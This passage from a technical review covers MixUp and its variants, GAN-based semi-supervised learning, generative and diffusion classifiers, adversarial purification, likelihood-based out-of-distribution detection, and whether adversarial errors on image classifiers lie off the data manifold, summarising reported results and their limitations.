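Most of the gain seems to come from the blended labels. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave an error of 5.53%. Blending the images but keeping the label of the image with the larger share gave 5.17%, and blending the labels too gave 4.24%. Blending only images of the same class didn't produce the gains. MixUp also makes wrong labels harder to memorise. When Zhang and colleagues randomised half the training labels, the final test error was 12.7% with MixUp and 44.6% without it.

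### A linear rule outside the manifold

Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018), in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*, explain the gain by the freedom that training leaves off the manifold. Among the classifiers that are perfect on the manifold, MixUp narrows the choice to those whose output probabilities $G$ satisfy

$$G(\lambda x + (1-\lambda)x') = \lambda\, G(x) + (1-\lambda)\, G(x')$$

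for images $x$ and $x'$ of different classes. On the way from a cat to a truck, the output must therefore change in a straight line from "cat" to "truck". Fewer classifiers meet this condition, so there is less room for overfitting. Guo and colleagues describe their account as mainly qualitative.

MixUp's labelling rule fails if the blend is itself a natural image. An equal blend of a handwritten 1 and a handwritten 5 can look like an 8, but MixUp labels it half "1" and half "5". If the blend coincides with a real 8, which is labelled "8", no classifier can fit both labels, and the network has to fit the real digits less well. Guo and colleagues call this manifold intrusion.

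A mixed image is unlikely to match a real one exactly in a space with thousands of dimensions, but a close match could also do harm, because networks tend to give similar images similar outputs. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) constructs a dataset on which training with MixUp fails to fit the original examples, but proves that it fits them under mild conditions.

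Intrusion may be more common in text. *inversedMixup* (2026) blends the numerical codes of two sentences and turns the result back into a readable sentence. Manual inspection showed intrusion at every blending ratio, with some sentences clearly belonging to one of the two original classes and others to a third. Performance improved when a language model gave each new sentence a single label. The language model tries to find the right label instead of interpolating between the original two, which is possible only because the blend has been turned into a meaningful sentence.

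### Avoiding intrusion

Guo and colleagues' remedy, AdaMixUp, learns which weights to use when blending each pair of images. One network outputs a narrow range of weights. A second, the intrusion discriminator, learns to distinguish blends from original images, and the first learns to output weights that make the blends easy to distinguish. The classifier trains on both the originals and the blends. The table shows error rates in percent.

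| Dataset | Ordinary training | MixUp | AdaMixUp |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 7.37 | 6.92 | 6.21 |
| House numbers | 4.50 | 3.80 | 3.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.53 | 4.24 | 3.52 |
| CIFAR-100 | 25.6 | 21.14 | 20.97 |
| CIFAR-10, a fifth of the training images | 7.68 | 7.88 | 6.85 |
| CIFAR-100, a fifth of the training images | 28.47 | 29.39 | 26.72 |
| ImageNet at low resolution | 53.00 | 54.89 | 49.17 |

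MixUp did worse than ordinary training on four of the eight datasets, while AdaMixUp did better on all eight. Removing the discriminator raised AdaMixUp's error from 3.52% to 3.83% on CIFAR-10 and from 20.97% to 24.75% on CIFAR-100, so avoiding blends that look real seems to matter. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to MixUp, because it used a default $\alpha$ while AdaMixUp learned its weights. Zhang and colleagues had already found that MixUp needs a small $\alpha$ on ImageNet and underfits with a large one.

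*Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality* (Baena, Drumetz and Gripon, 2022) uses distance instead of a learned discriminator. A long line between two images is more likely to pass through a third class, so the paper's method, Local Mixup, multiplies the loss on each blend by $e^{-\alpha d}$, where $d$ is the distance between the two original images and $\alpha$ is unrelated to MixUp's $\alpha$. Local Mixup clearly beat MixUp on two interlocking spirals, where long lines often cross the other class.

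On real images the differences were small. The error rates for ordinary training, MixUp and Local Mixup were 4.98%, 4.13% and 4.03% on CIFAR-10, 6.20%, 6.36% and 5.97% on Fashion-MNIST, and 10.01%, 8.31% and 8.20% on house numbers. Local Mixup beat both alternatives by more than the margin of error only on CIFAR-10, where each method was run 100 times. Baena and colleagues also chose $\alpha$ by its test error, which makes the result look better than it should.

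Excluding distant pairs did not improve on MixUp. Zhang and colleagues had similarly found that blending random pairs gave a lower error (4.24%) than blending each image with one of its 200 nearest neighbours (4.98%). Blends of distant pairs therefore seem useful on photographs, even if some of them intrude. Neither Guo and colleagues nor Baena and colleagues report any test against adversarial attacks.

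### When MixUp helps and when it harms

Very long training can undo the benefit of MixUp. In *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on CIFAR-10 for up to 1,600 passes. Without other changes to the images, such as random cropping, test accuracy with MixUp began to fall after about 200 passes and kept falling, while accuracy with ordinary training did not. With cropping and mirroring, the decline with MixUp began much later.

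They attribute it to noise in the labels. Unless the true class probabilities happen to change linearly between images, some blends get a wrong label, and intrusion into a third class is the worst case. Their analysis uses a simpler regression model, which for a single parameter $\theta$ reduces to

$$\theta_t = \theta^* + (\theta_0 - \theta^*)\,e^{-ct} + (1-e^{-ct})\,\theta^{\text{noise}}$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the value that correct labels would produce, $\theta^{\text{noise}}$ is the shift caused by wrong ones, and $c$ is the speed of learning. If $\theta_0 = 0$, $\theta^* = 1$ and $\theta^{\text{noise}} = 0.2$, the parameter rises through the correct value of 1 and settles at 1.2, so stopping early, when it is near 1, gives a better answer than minimising the loss.

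The interpolation rule can also conflict with the shape of the model, even when no third class is involved. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) uses data in which 25% of labels are positive at $x = -1$ and 75% at $x = 1$. An ordinary logistic model fits these frequencies exactly, but its output follows an S-shaped curve, while MixUp's targets lie on a straight line. The best MixUp solution therefore differs, though only slightly in this case, giving about 74.8% instead of 75% at $x = 1$.

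Mixing training images still helps newer networks such as vision transformers. In *MergeMix* (2025), a small vision transformer reached 75.5% accuracy on ImageNet with ordinary training, 78.7% with MixUp and 80.2% with CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another and blends the labels in proportion to area. MixUp also helped when up to 70% of the image was hidden, but with 90% hidden it reached only 33.1%, compared with 34.1% for ordinary training and 39.7% for CutMix. *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization* (2025) offers a theoretical explanation in which mixing in features from other images mainly helps with noisy data.

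How much blending helps also depends on the type of corruption. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) trains small networks to imitate larger ones on blended images, then tests them on corrupted CIFAR-100 photographs. The gains were largest for smooth corruptions, which resemble blends, and smaller for fine-grained noise. When the corruption severely degraded fine detail, the networks did worse than the baseline.

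*Confidently Wrong* (2026) found that models trained with MixUp were no more confident on unfamiliar inputs farther from the training data than models trained the ordinary way. MixUp's targets include no "none of these" answer, so this is a useful side effect that the method doesn't specify.

### MixUp under attack

Zhang and colleagues tested robustness and reported that MixUp improved it significantly. They attacked ImageNet networks by changing each pixel by up to four brightness levels. Under a one-step attack, the error rate was 90.7% for the ordinary network and 75.2% for the one trained with MixUp. Under a ten-step attack, the rates were 99.9% and 99.6%, so MixUp gave almost no protection against a determined attacker with access to the network. It did help against attacks made with a different network.

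MixUp adds little robustness because it specifies outputs only along lines between training images, while an attacker can move in any direction. The roughly 1.25 billion lines between CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images have no volume in a 3,072-dimensional space. *Manifold Mixup* (2018) gives the same reason for expecting little robustness from its own method, which blends the signals inside a network instead of the pixels. The method improved resistance to one-step attacks but not significantly to stronger ones.

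Combining MixUp with adversarial training doesn't obviously solve the problem. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) compares this combination with a method that adapts the attack radius to each image. On the larger of two networks, the MixUp combination had higher clean accuracy, 92.6% against 90.7%. But when the attack went from 10 steps to 1,000, its robust accuracy fell from 45.0% to 36.4%, while the adaptive method's fell from 48.5% to 46.5%.

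### Fake images that mark the gaps

Blended images are labelled by how close they are to each class. Another option is to label everything between the classes as fake, so that the class boundaries run through the gaps. *Good Semi-supervised Learning That Requires a Bad GAN* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2017) studied this in semi-supervised learning, where only a few training images have labels. It used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator makes images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones.

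In their version, the discriminator is also the classifier. It has $K$ ordinary classes and an extra class, $K+1$, for fakes. Unlike the extra classes used for rejection, this one serves only during training. The classifier maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{labelled}} \log P(y \mid x, y \le K) + \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}} \log P(y \le K \mid x) + \mathbb{E}_{\text{fake}} \log P(K+1 \mid x)$$

The first term rewards correct labels, the second rewards assigning unlabelled real images to any ordinary class, and the third rewards recognising fakes.

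Dai and colleagues argue that making the fakes more realistic can make them less useful to the classifier. If the generator reproduced the real distribution perfectly, real and fake images would be indistinguishable, and the classifier would do best by giving every image a 50% chance of being fake. It could do this however it divided the other 50% among the ordinary classes on unlabelled images, so the fakes would give it no reason to prefer one division to another.

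Suppose the fakes fill the gaps between classes. The network turns an image into a list of features $f$, then gives class $k$ the score $w_k \cdot f$, with the score for "fake" fixed at zero. After successful training, every real image has a positive score for at least one ordinary class, and every fake has negative scores for all of them.

If the classifier mistook an unlabelled cat for a truck, the cat's truck score would be positive, say 1. A labelled truck also has a positive truck score, say 3. Scores are linear in the features, so every point on the line between the two would have a positive truck score, with the midpoint scoring 2. But that line crosses the gap between cats and trucks, where the fakes have forced all scores below zero. This is a contradiction, so the mistake can't occur. The argument applies to the network's feature space, where the gaps needn't correspond to simple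 blends of pixels.

To approximate such a generator, Dai and colleagues rewarded it for producing varied images and penalised it for images to which a separate density model assigned too high a probability. Another term kept the average features of the generated images close to those of real ones. Using this generator instead of one trained only to match average features cut the error rate from 6.83% to 4.25% on house numbers with 1,000 labels, and from 16.14% to 14.41% on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels. On MNIST with 100 labels, mistakes per 10,000 digits fell from 85.0 to 79.5.

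These results only partly support the argument. The whole gain on CIFAR-10 and most of the gain on house numbers came from more varied fakes. The penalty on likely images, which tests the idea of a bad generator most directly, made almost no difference on house numbers, and Dai and colleagues didn't try it on CIFAR-10. They point out that the fake house numbers were already unrealistic, so there was little to penalise. On MNIST, where many fakes looked real, the penalty accounted for the improvement, but the difference of 5.5 mistakes was smaller than the variation between runs. Dai and colleagues report no tests against adversarial attacks.

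### How bad must the generator be?

Liu and Xiang (2020) object to both halves of the argument in *How Does GAN-based Semi-supervised Learning Work?* They prove that a classifier of unlimited capacity is free to divide up the ordinary classes in any way with every generator, not just a perfect one, so this freedom can't show that a perfect generator is worse than others.

They also consider it far too strong to assume that the fakes fill the whole complement of the data, which is nearly the entire space. The proof only requires that, for each real image that might be misclassified, a fake lies on a line between it and a labelled example of the wrong class. An ordinary, imperfect generator might produce these fakes, but they must still be widely spread because the condition applies to every such image.

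Liu and Xiang state an assumption that Dai and colleagues left out, that every connected part of the data contains at least one labelled example. They illustrate it with three separate discs of points, two of which belong to the same class. With a label in every disc, the classifier learned the right boundary. When one of the two discs that share a class had no label, the class it was assigned varied between training runs, because fake examples can show that a disc is separate from the others but not which class it belongs to.

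### Separate penalties along and off the manifold

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Tangent-Normal Adversarial Regularization for Semi-supervised Learning*, specify the output around each image instead of between classes. They start from virtual adversarial training, which penalises the largest change in a network's output that a small perturbation $r$ can cause:

$$R(x) = \max_{\|r\| \le \epsilon} \mathrm{dist}\big(p(y \mid x),\ p(y \mid x+r)\big)$$

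This penalty compares two outputs of the network, so it works on unlabelled images. Yu and colleagues split it into one penalty for perturbations tangent to the data manifold and another for perturbations normal to it, with a separate size limit for each kind of perturbation. They use the tangent penalty because they assume labels change slowly along the manifold, and the normal penalty because they assume small departures from the manifold are noise.

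Yu and colleagues estimate the tangent directions with a learned generator, by making small changes to an image's code. They search over a few iterations for the change that affects the classifier most, which gives a tangent perturbation $r_\parallel$. A true normal perturbation would be at right angles to every tangent direction, but finding one takes a lot of computation, so they only push theirs towards a right angle with $r_\parallel$. Their "normal" perturbations can therefore still contain movement along the manifold.

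The table compares the error rates of the full method with those of each penalty alone.

| Dataset and number of labels | Virtual adversarial training | Tangent only | Normal only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 100 | 27.69 | 26.45 | 27.83 | 23.35 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 1,000 | 14.51 | 14.02 | 15.44 | 12.86 |
| House numbers, 1,000 | 4.28 | 5.62 | 4.05 | 3.80 |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | 13.15 | 13.87 | 15.91 | 12.06 |

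Both penalties help, but which one helps more depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, adding the normal penalty to the tangent one lowered the error by 1.8 points, while adding the tangent penalty to the normal one lowered it by 3.9. On house numbers, the normal penalty contributed more. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the normal penalty alone did worse than virtual adversarial training, which doesn't distinguish between tangent and normal directions.

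Accuracy also depends on how well the manifold is estimated. On two concentric rings with six labelled points, the error was 12.45% with a rough estimate and zero with the exact manifold, compared with 23.8% for virtual adversarial training. Although the method trains on worst-case perturbations, Yu and colleagues report only errors on unaltered images, so it is unknown whether the normal penalty makes the network harder to attack.

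## Deriving the answer from a model of the data

Nearest labels, fading confidence and blended labels are all rules written by hand. The alternative is to model how the images of each class arise and calculate the output from that model, on and off the manifold. If the model is right, nobody has to choose a radius or decide how fast confidence should fall.

A generative classifier works this way. It learns $p(x \mid k)$, which is how likely the input $x$ is under class $k$, and then applies Bayes' rule:

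$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid k)\,p(k)}{\sum_j p(x \mid j)\,p(j)}$$

where $p(k)$ is the share of inputs that belong to class $k$. Ordinary classifiers learn $p(k \mid x)$ directly, and researchers call them discriminative.

### Two bell curves

Suppose that an input is a single number and that there are two equally common classes. Each has a normal density with variance 1, one centred at −1 and the other at +1. The log-odds in favour of the second class are

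$$\log\frac{p(x \mid +1)}{p(x \mid -1)} = \frac{(x+1)^2 - (x-1)^2}{2} = 2x$$

At $x = 0$ the classes are equally probable. At $x = 10$ the log-odds are 20, so the chance that the input belongs to class −1 is about two in a billion. Yet class +1 hardly ever produces such an input either, because its density at 10 is only $e^{-40.5}$ (about $3 \times 10^{-18}$) times its peak.

Confidence grows without limit along this line, as it does in a ReLU network, but here the growth follows from the assumed densities rather than from an accident of training. If every input really comes from one of the two densities, an input at 10 almost certainly came from class +1. In practice, it more likely came from neither. Class probabilities assume that one of the classes produced the input, so abstention also needs the input likelihood, $p(x) = \sum_j p(x \mid j)\,p(j)$, which is tiny at 10 and substantial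 at 0. A discriminative classifier can learn the function $2x$ equally well, but it doesn't learn $p(x)$.

### Generative classifiers under attack

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, built generative classifiers from variational autoencoders, networks that learn to turn short random codes into images. They also used two likelihood tests to reject inputs. The first rejects an input if $-\log p(x)$ is too far above its average on the training data. The second applies the same kind of threshold to the joint likelihood of the input and the predicted class, because a cat image altered to be classified as "dog" should be very unlikely under the model of dog images. They set the thresholds to reject 5% of clean training images.

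On 1,000 MNIST digits, a repeated gradient attack with a limit of 0.3 reduced the accuracy of Li, Bradshaw and Sharma's four designs to between 2% and 30%, though discriminative networks generally did even worse. An attack that only estimated the gradients left the four designs with 56% to 79% accuracy. Since exact gradients did more damage, the researchers concluded that the classifiers weren't robust merely because their gradients were hidden from the attacker.

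The likelihood tests caught successful attacks on digits once the changes reached 0.3, by which point the distortion was obvious. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma also tried an attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector, which evaded detection more often but fooled the classifier less often.

Photographs were harder to classify, and the fully generative classifiers labelled fewer than half of the clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. The main tests on photographs therefore used only two classes, airplanes and frogs. In these tests, the likelihood tests missed attacks with changes of 0.1, which were plainly visible and often succeeded. A model that measures error pixel by pixel may be a poor model of photographs. When Li, Bradshaw and Sharma modelled the internal features of an ordinary network instead of the pixels, accuracy on all ten classes was about 90%, and the combination withstood attacks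 better than the ordinary network alone.

Better accuracy on clean images didn't by itself bring robustness. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, attacked three earlier generative classifiers that were 93% to 96% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images. With perturbations limited to 8/255, two of them had a robust accuracy of 0% and the third 8.2%.

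### Classifying with a diffusion model

Chen, Dong and colleagues built their own classifier from a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. Training adds random noise of varying strength to images and teaches the network to predict that noise. To generate an image, the network starts from pure noise and removes it little by little. Many of these networks also take a class label as a hint, which makes them usable as classifiers:

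$$p(k \mid x) \approx \frac{\exp\big(-\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, k) - \epsilon\|^2\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(-\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, j) - \epsilon\|^2\big)}$$

Here $x_t$ is a copy of the image with noise $\epsilon$ at level $t$, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction of that noise given the hint $k$. If the image shows a cat, the hint "cat" should make the prediction more accurate, so the classifier picks the class with the smallest average error. The error can replace the likelihood because it gives a lower bound on $\log p(x \mid k)$, though the bound may be loose.

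In theory, this approach gives a rule much like the nearest-label rule. Chen, Dong and colleagues derived the best possible diffusion model for a finite set of images and found that a classifier built from it favours the class whose examples lie closest to the input, averaged over noise levels. This classifier had a robust accuracy of 100% on CIFAR-10. But the ideal model also fits the test images, so an attacked test image normally stays closest to its own original. The result is therefore little evidence of how a classifier would handle new images.

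The trained classifier had a robust accuracy of 35.94%. Its noise-prediction error on attacked images was much larger than the ideal model's, so it modelled the data poorly there. Chen, Dong and colleagues added a step before classification that adjusts each pixel by up to 8/255 to make the image more likely overall, without regard to class. This raised robust accuracy to 75.67% and lowered clean accuracy from 93.55% to 89.85%. With this step, the classifier also had a robust accuracy of 89.45% against a different kind of attack, which warps the image slightly, compared with 2.93% for a network adversarially trained on pixel changes.

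The figure of 75.67% is about level with the RobustBench record but less certain, because it comes from only 512 images and the attack used approximate gradients. Computing exact gradients through the five adjustment steps took too much memory. With a single step, exact gradients were feasible and made little difference (69.53% against 69.92%), but the difference could be larger with five steps.

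A proof removes this kind of doubt. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, showed that a diffusion classifier's output can change only gradually with its input, because it averages over added noise. This alone guarantees that the prediction stays the same within an average straight-line distance of only 0.156. They certified larger distances by extending the classifier to noisy images and combining it with randomised smoothing. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 82.2% at a distance of 0.25, 70.7% at 0.5 and 54.5% at 0.75. These distances are still short, since changing every coordinate by 8/255 moves an image a distance of 1.7. The best figures also required about a billion evaluations of the network for each image.

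### Shortcuts and the price of avoiding them

A model of the whole image might also help with generalisation. In CelebA, a standard dataset, most photographs of blond people are of women, so a classifier of hair colour can do well by recognising gender. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) compared ordinary and generative classifiers on five datasets with such shortcuts. The generative classifiers used diffusion models for images and a language model for text. The table shows accuracy in percent, first on data like the training data and then on a shifted test. The shifted test uses the group with the lowest accuracy, data from a new source, or both.

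| Dataset | Ordinary, similar data | Generative, similar data | Ordinary, shifted test | Generative, shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds) | 88.8 | 96.8 | 32.2 | 79.4 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 92.4 | 91.2 | 50.5 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon (tissue slides, new hospital) | 95.2 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1 | 62.8 | 27.5 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 90.6 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 61.4 |

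Their explanation is that once a discriminative network can classify most examples through the shortcut, its loss flattens and further training does little to make it learn anything else. A generative model has to model everything in the image. Larger discriminative networks didn't close the gap on Waterbirds, and training a discriminative network to also model the text didn't help on CivilComments.

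They analysed the effect with linear discriminant analysis, which fits a normal density to each class with a shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The weights on the features are $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{+1} - \mu_{-1})$, which gives $2x$ for the two bell curves. In their example, a core feature is centred at +1 or −1 with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a shortcut feature agrees with the label 90% of the time. With unlimited data, a typical core feature contributes $2/\sigma^2$ to the log-odds, while the shortcut contributes 4.4 regardless of its scale. At $\sigma = 0.15$ the core feature contributes 89, so the shortcut hardly matters. At $\sigma = 0.6$ the core feature contributes 5.6, so a misleading shortcut nearly cancels it. In their experiments at $\sigma = 0.15$, the generative method used the shortcut far less than logistic regression did. At $\sigma = 0.6$, it was less accurate than logistic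 regression on both kinds of test.

So the advantage depends on the data and may also depend on the type of generative model. Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025), in *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, compared a diffusion classifier with one based on an autoregressive model, which converts an image into a sequence of symbols and predicts them from coarse to fine. On sketches of ImageNet objects, the diffusion classifier was 53.7% accurate, the autoregressive one 34.0% and ResNet-50, a standard discriminative network, 45.5%. They therefore suspect that robustness to this shift comes from training on noisy images rather than from the generative objective. That explanation may not hold for every kind of shift, because the text classifier of Li, Kumar and Pathak was also autoregressive and did resist shortcuts.

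The amount of computation is a more immediate obstacle. A generative classifier evaluates the input under every class, and a diffusion classifier does so at many noise levels. With 100 ImageNet classes, Chen, Inouye and Gao measured 415,056 billion arithmetic operations per image for the diffusion classifier, which was 90.3% accurate, and 4.1 billion for ResNet-50, which was 91.9% accurate. Their autoregressive classifier needed 4,649 billion operations and was 89.3% accurate.

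### Purification

Purification uses a model of the data to clean the input, and an ordinary classifier then labels the result. If $f$ is the purifier and $g$ the classifier, the output is $g(f(x))$. The purifier is supposed to move an off-manifold input back towards the manifold, where the classifier has been trained.

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, both from 2018, are early versions of this approach. PixelDefend alters pixels slightly to make the image more likely under a model that predicts each pixel from earlier ones. Defense-GAN replaces the input with a similar image from a generator. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023) report that most defences of this kind obscured the gradients that standard attacks use, and failed against attacks adapted to them.

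Diffusion models revived the idea. DiffPure (2022) adds enough noise to an image to mask a small perturbation, then removes the noise with a diffusion model. Its developers reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Independent evaluations with more exact gradients gave much lower figures, including 44.53% in Chen, Dong and colleagues' 2023 tests and 45.83% in *ADBM* (2024). *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) also found that DiffPure and a similar method did worse than their developers had reported.

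Much of the remaining robustness comes from randomness. DiffPure draws new noise every time, so an attack prepared against one draw meets a different one. When Liu and Wei (2025) used the same noise for the attack and the test in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, robust accuracy for their diffusion purifier fell from 71.9% to 23.7% on CIFAR-10, and from 63.7% to 29.5% on ImageNet at 4/255. The lower figures understate robustness in use, because an attacker normally can't know the noise in advance. The higher ones overstate it, since averaging the gradients over several draws already lowered the CIFAR-10 figure to 59.3%, and Liu and Wei expect attacks better matched to the noise to lower it further.

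They also rejected the explanation that purification works by restoring the original image. In one CIFAR-10 test, attacked images were on average 1.08 from the originals before purification and 3.64 afterwards. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) similarly finds that purifiers rarely undo a perturbation and mostly smooth its effect. For a fixed draw of noise, the purifier shrinks the neighbourhood of an image. Points that start about 1.0 from their centre end up about 0.24 from it, so fewer of them cross the classifier's boundary.

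The shrinkage isn't the same in every direction. For normally distributed data, a step of size $h$ towards higher likelihood multiplies a displacement by

$$1 - \frac{h}{\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the data in that direction. With $h = 0.005$, ten steps reduce a displacement to 0.1% of its size if the variance is 0.01, but only to 95% if the variance is 1. Liu and Wei observed the same pattern in diffusion models, which remove most of an off-manifold perturbation and preserve movement along the manifold. Even a good purifier therefore leaves on-manifold adversarial examples for the classifier to deal with.

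An attacker can exploit this with smooth changes that resemble natural variation. *TARO* (2026) tested one such attack on CIFAR-10 and measured a robust accuracy of 0.0% for two standard diffusion purifiers and a substantially higher accuracy for its own. The attack limits visible differences instead of the change to each pixel, so these results aren't directly comparable with the figures at 8/255.

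A purifier also has its own training data. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) reports that DiffPure's robust accuracy dropped from 89.45% on CIFAR-10 to 69.0% on CIFAR-100, which the purifier hadn't been trained on. Part of the drop is probably because choosing among a hundred classes is harder, and the high CIFAR-10 figure suggests that the attack was fairly weak.

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) notes that the leading networks on RobustBench still rely on adversarial training. Its method uses diffusion models only during training, to supply synthetic images and useful internal features, so the finished classifier takes no more compute to run.

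### When foreign inputs look likely

Rejecting unlikely inputs works only if inputs unlike the training data are unlikely under the model. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a generative model, on CIFAR-10 and tested it on photographs of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a more likely image. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46 and house numbers 2.39. Over 3,072 dimensions, this difference makes a typical house number about $2^{3300}$ times as likely under Glow as a typical CIFAR-10 image. Two other types of model also assigned higher likelihood to the house numbers, and a model trained on clothing assigned higher likelihood to handwritten digits than to clothing.

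One reason is that simple images get high likelihoods. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found a clear negative correlation between an image's complexity and its likelihood. Correcting for complexity made likelihood a useful test for out-of-distribution images.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, point to a more general cause, which is that the most likely inputs need not be typical. In 3,072 dimensions, a normal density with variance 1 in every direction is highest at its centre, but nearly all samples lie about 55 units away. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore check whether an input's likelihood is close to the usual value, and reject the input if its likelihood is too high or too low. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma had rejected only inputs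 whose likelihood was too low, and suggested a second threshold as future work.

Results with this repair are mixed. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) combined it with diffusion models and reported significant gains in detecting house numbers and blank images. *Trust The Typical* (2026) argues that typicality tests and similar corrections still struggle in high dimensions. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), a modern diffusion model failed badly at recognising photographs of textures as out-of-distribution.

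The last of these works also argues that even a perfectly estimated density can be the wrong test. If dogs come in many more breeds than cats, a model that captures the frequency of each breed can rate any given dog as far more foreign than any cat, which is useless for detecting an image of neither, such as a toaster. The best test depends on what the foreign inputs are like.

In the example of the two bell curves, suppose that 1% of inputs come from neither class and are spread evenly between −100 and 100. If we treat these foreign inputs as a third class in Bayes' rule, an input at 10 is almost certainly foreign, while an input at 0 has only a 0.02% chance of being foreign. But if the foreign inputs actually cluster around 0, this classifier accepts nearly all of them. Someone has to choose the density of the foreign inputs without having seen them, so this method still relies on a rule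 written by hand.

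## Do adversarial errors come from leaving the manifold?

A rule for a classifier's outputs off the manifold can directly fix only the errors that occur there. If an attacker can fool the classifier with altered images that are themselves possible photographs, the classifier is wrong about natural inputs, and such a rule doesn't address that. Since nobody knows the exact manifold of photographs, the clearest experiments on where the errors lie use artificial data.

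### Curves that do or don't cross themselves

Kindermans and Staats ran one of these experiments on Squiggles, their dataset of synthetic curves drawn in images of 60 by 60 pixels. In the version they studied most, 1,200 random numbers define a sum of 300 waves. A program computes 100 points along the curve, checks for a crossing and draws the image. The 100 points have 200 coordinates, so the manifold has at most 200 dimensions, while the pixel space has 3,600. An attacker can follow gradients back to the 1,200 numbers and alter those instead of the pixels. The result is always a possible Squiggles image with a known true label.

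A ResNet-34, a standard image classifier, labelled 98.75% of new images correctly after training on 66 million images, each used once. The task needs this much data, since the same network reached only 89.35% with about 33,000 images and 97.95% with about 2 million.

Kindermans and Staats attacked along the manifold using nine sizes of change to the code, with 100 gradient steps each. The most damaging size reduced accuracy to 94.8%. Larger changes did less harm because they could make the curve easier to classify. The pixel attack made a change with a straight-line length of 0.15, which is very hard to see, and reduced accuracy to 12.86%, below the 65% that always answering "no crossing" would score.

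The two attacks also produced different kinds of mistake. Kindermans and Staats measured an image's difficulty by looking for the smallest change to its code that changes the true label. About 6% of all test images were within 0.01875 of the true boundary, compared with 53% of the images that the network misclassified without any attack. Errors from the on-manifold attack were closer to the boundary than typical images, though not as close as these ordinary mistakes. They also look ambiguous to people. Errors from the pixel attack were no closer than test images in general, so the network could be wrong about a large and obvious loop.

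They then trained a network on images with random noise added to every pixel. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.08, so its typical length was $0.08 \times \sqrt{3600} = 4.8$, 32 times the length of the attack. They describe this as inflating the manifold until it includes the attacked images. Accuracy under the pixel attack rose to 92.84%, and the remaining errors were about as close to the true boundary as ordinary mistakes. They attribute 92% of the successful attacks to leaving the manifold.

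This is strong evidence about where the errors on Squiggles lie. It is also evidence that a nearest-label rule can fix them, since noise training gives each noisy image the label of its original. It is weaker evidence about why the network failed there, because noise hides faint patterns in an image, so noise training would also help if the network had been relying on those patterns.

The defence weakened at a higher resolution. With 120 by 120 pixels, clean accuracy rose to 99.59%, and the best on-manifold attack reduced it only to 98.62%. A network trained with noise scored 96.50% against a pixel attack of length 0.15. But these images have four times as many pixels, so an attack must be twice as long to change each pixel by the same amount. At that length, 0.30, accuracy was 88.52%, compared with 92.84% for the equivalent attack on the smaller images. Kindermans and Staats expect the defence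 to need more and more data as the volume around the manifold grows.

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (2026) finds a similar trend in real images. On one dataset, the average squared change per pixel needed to fool a classifier was about 15 times smaller at a resolution of 400 than at 64. The paper does not establish whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry, the structure of the data or the networks themselves.

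### Errors on the manifold itself

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) found adversarial errors on the manifold itself. Their data, often called Adversarial Spheres, are random points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier predicts which sphere a point is on.

They trained a ReLU network on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then ran a gradient attack that moved the point back onto the sphere after every step, so its true label stayed the same. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

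Gilmer and colleagues proved that any classifier with a small error rate $\mu$ on the inner sphere must have errors close to most points. The average distance to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\mu$. With 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of about 0.10, and an error rate of one in ten million gives 0.23. A 100,000-fold reduction in errors therefore only slightly more than doubles the distance.

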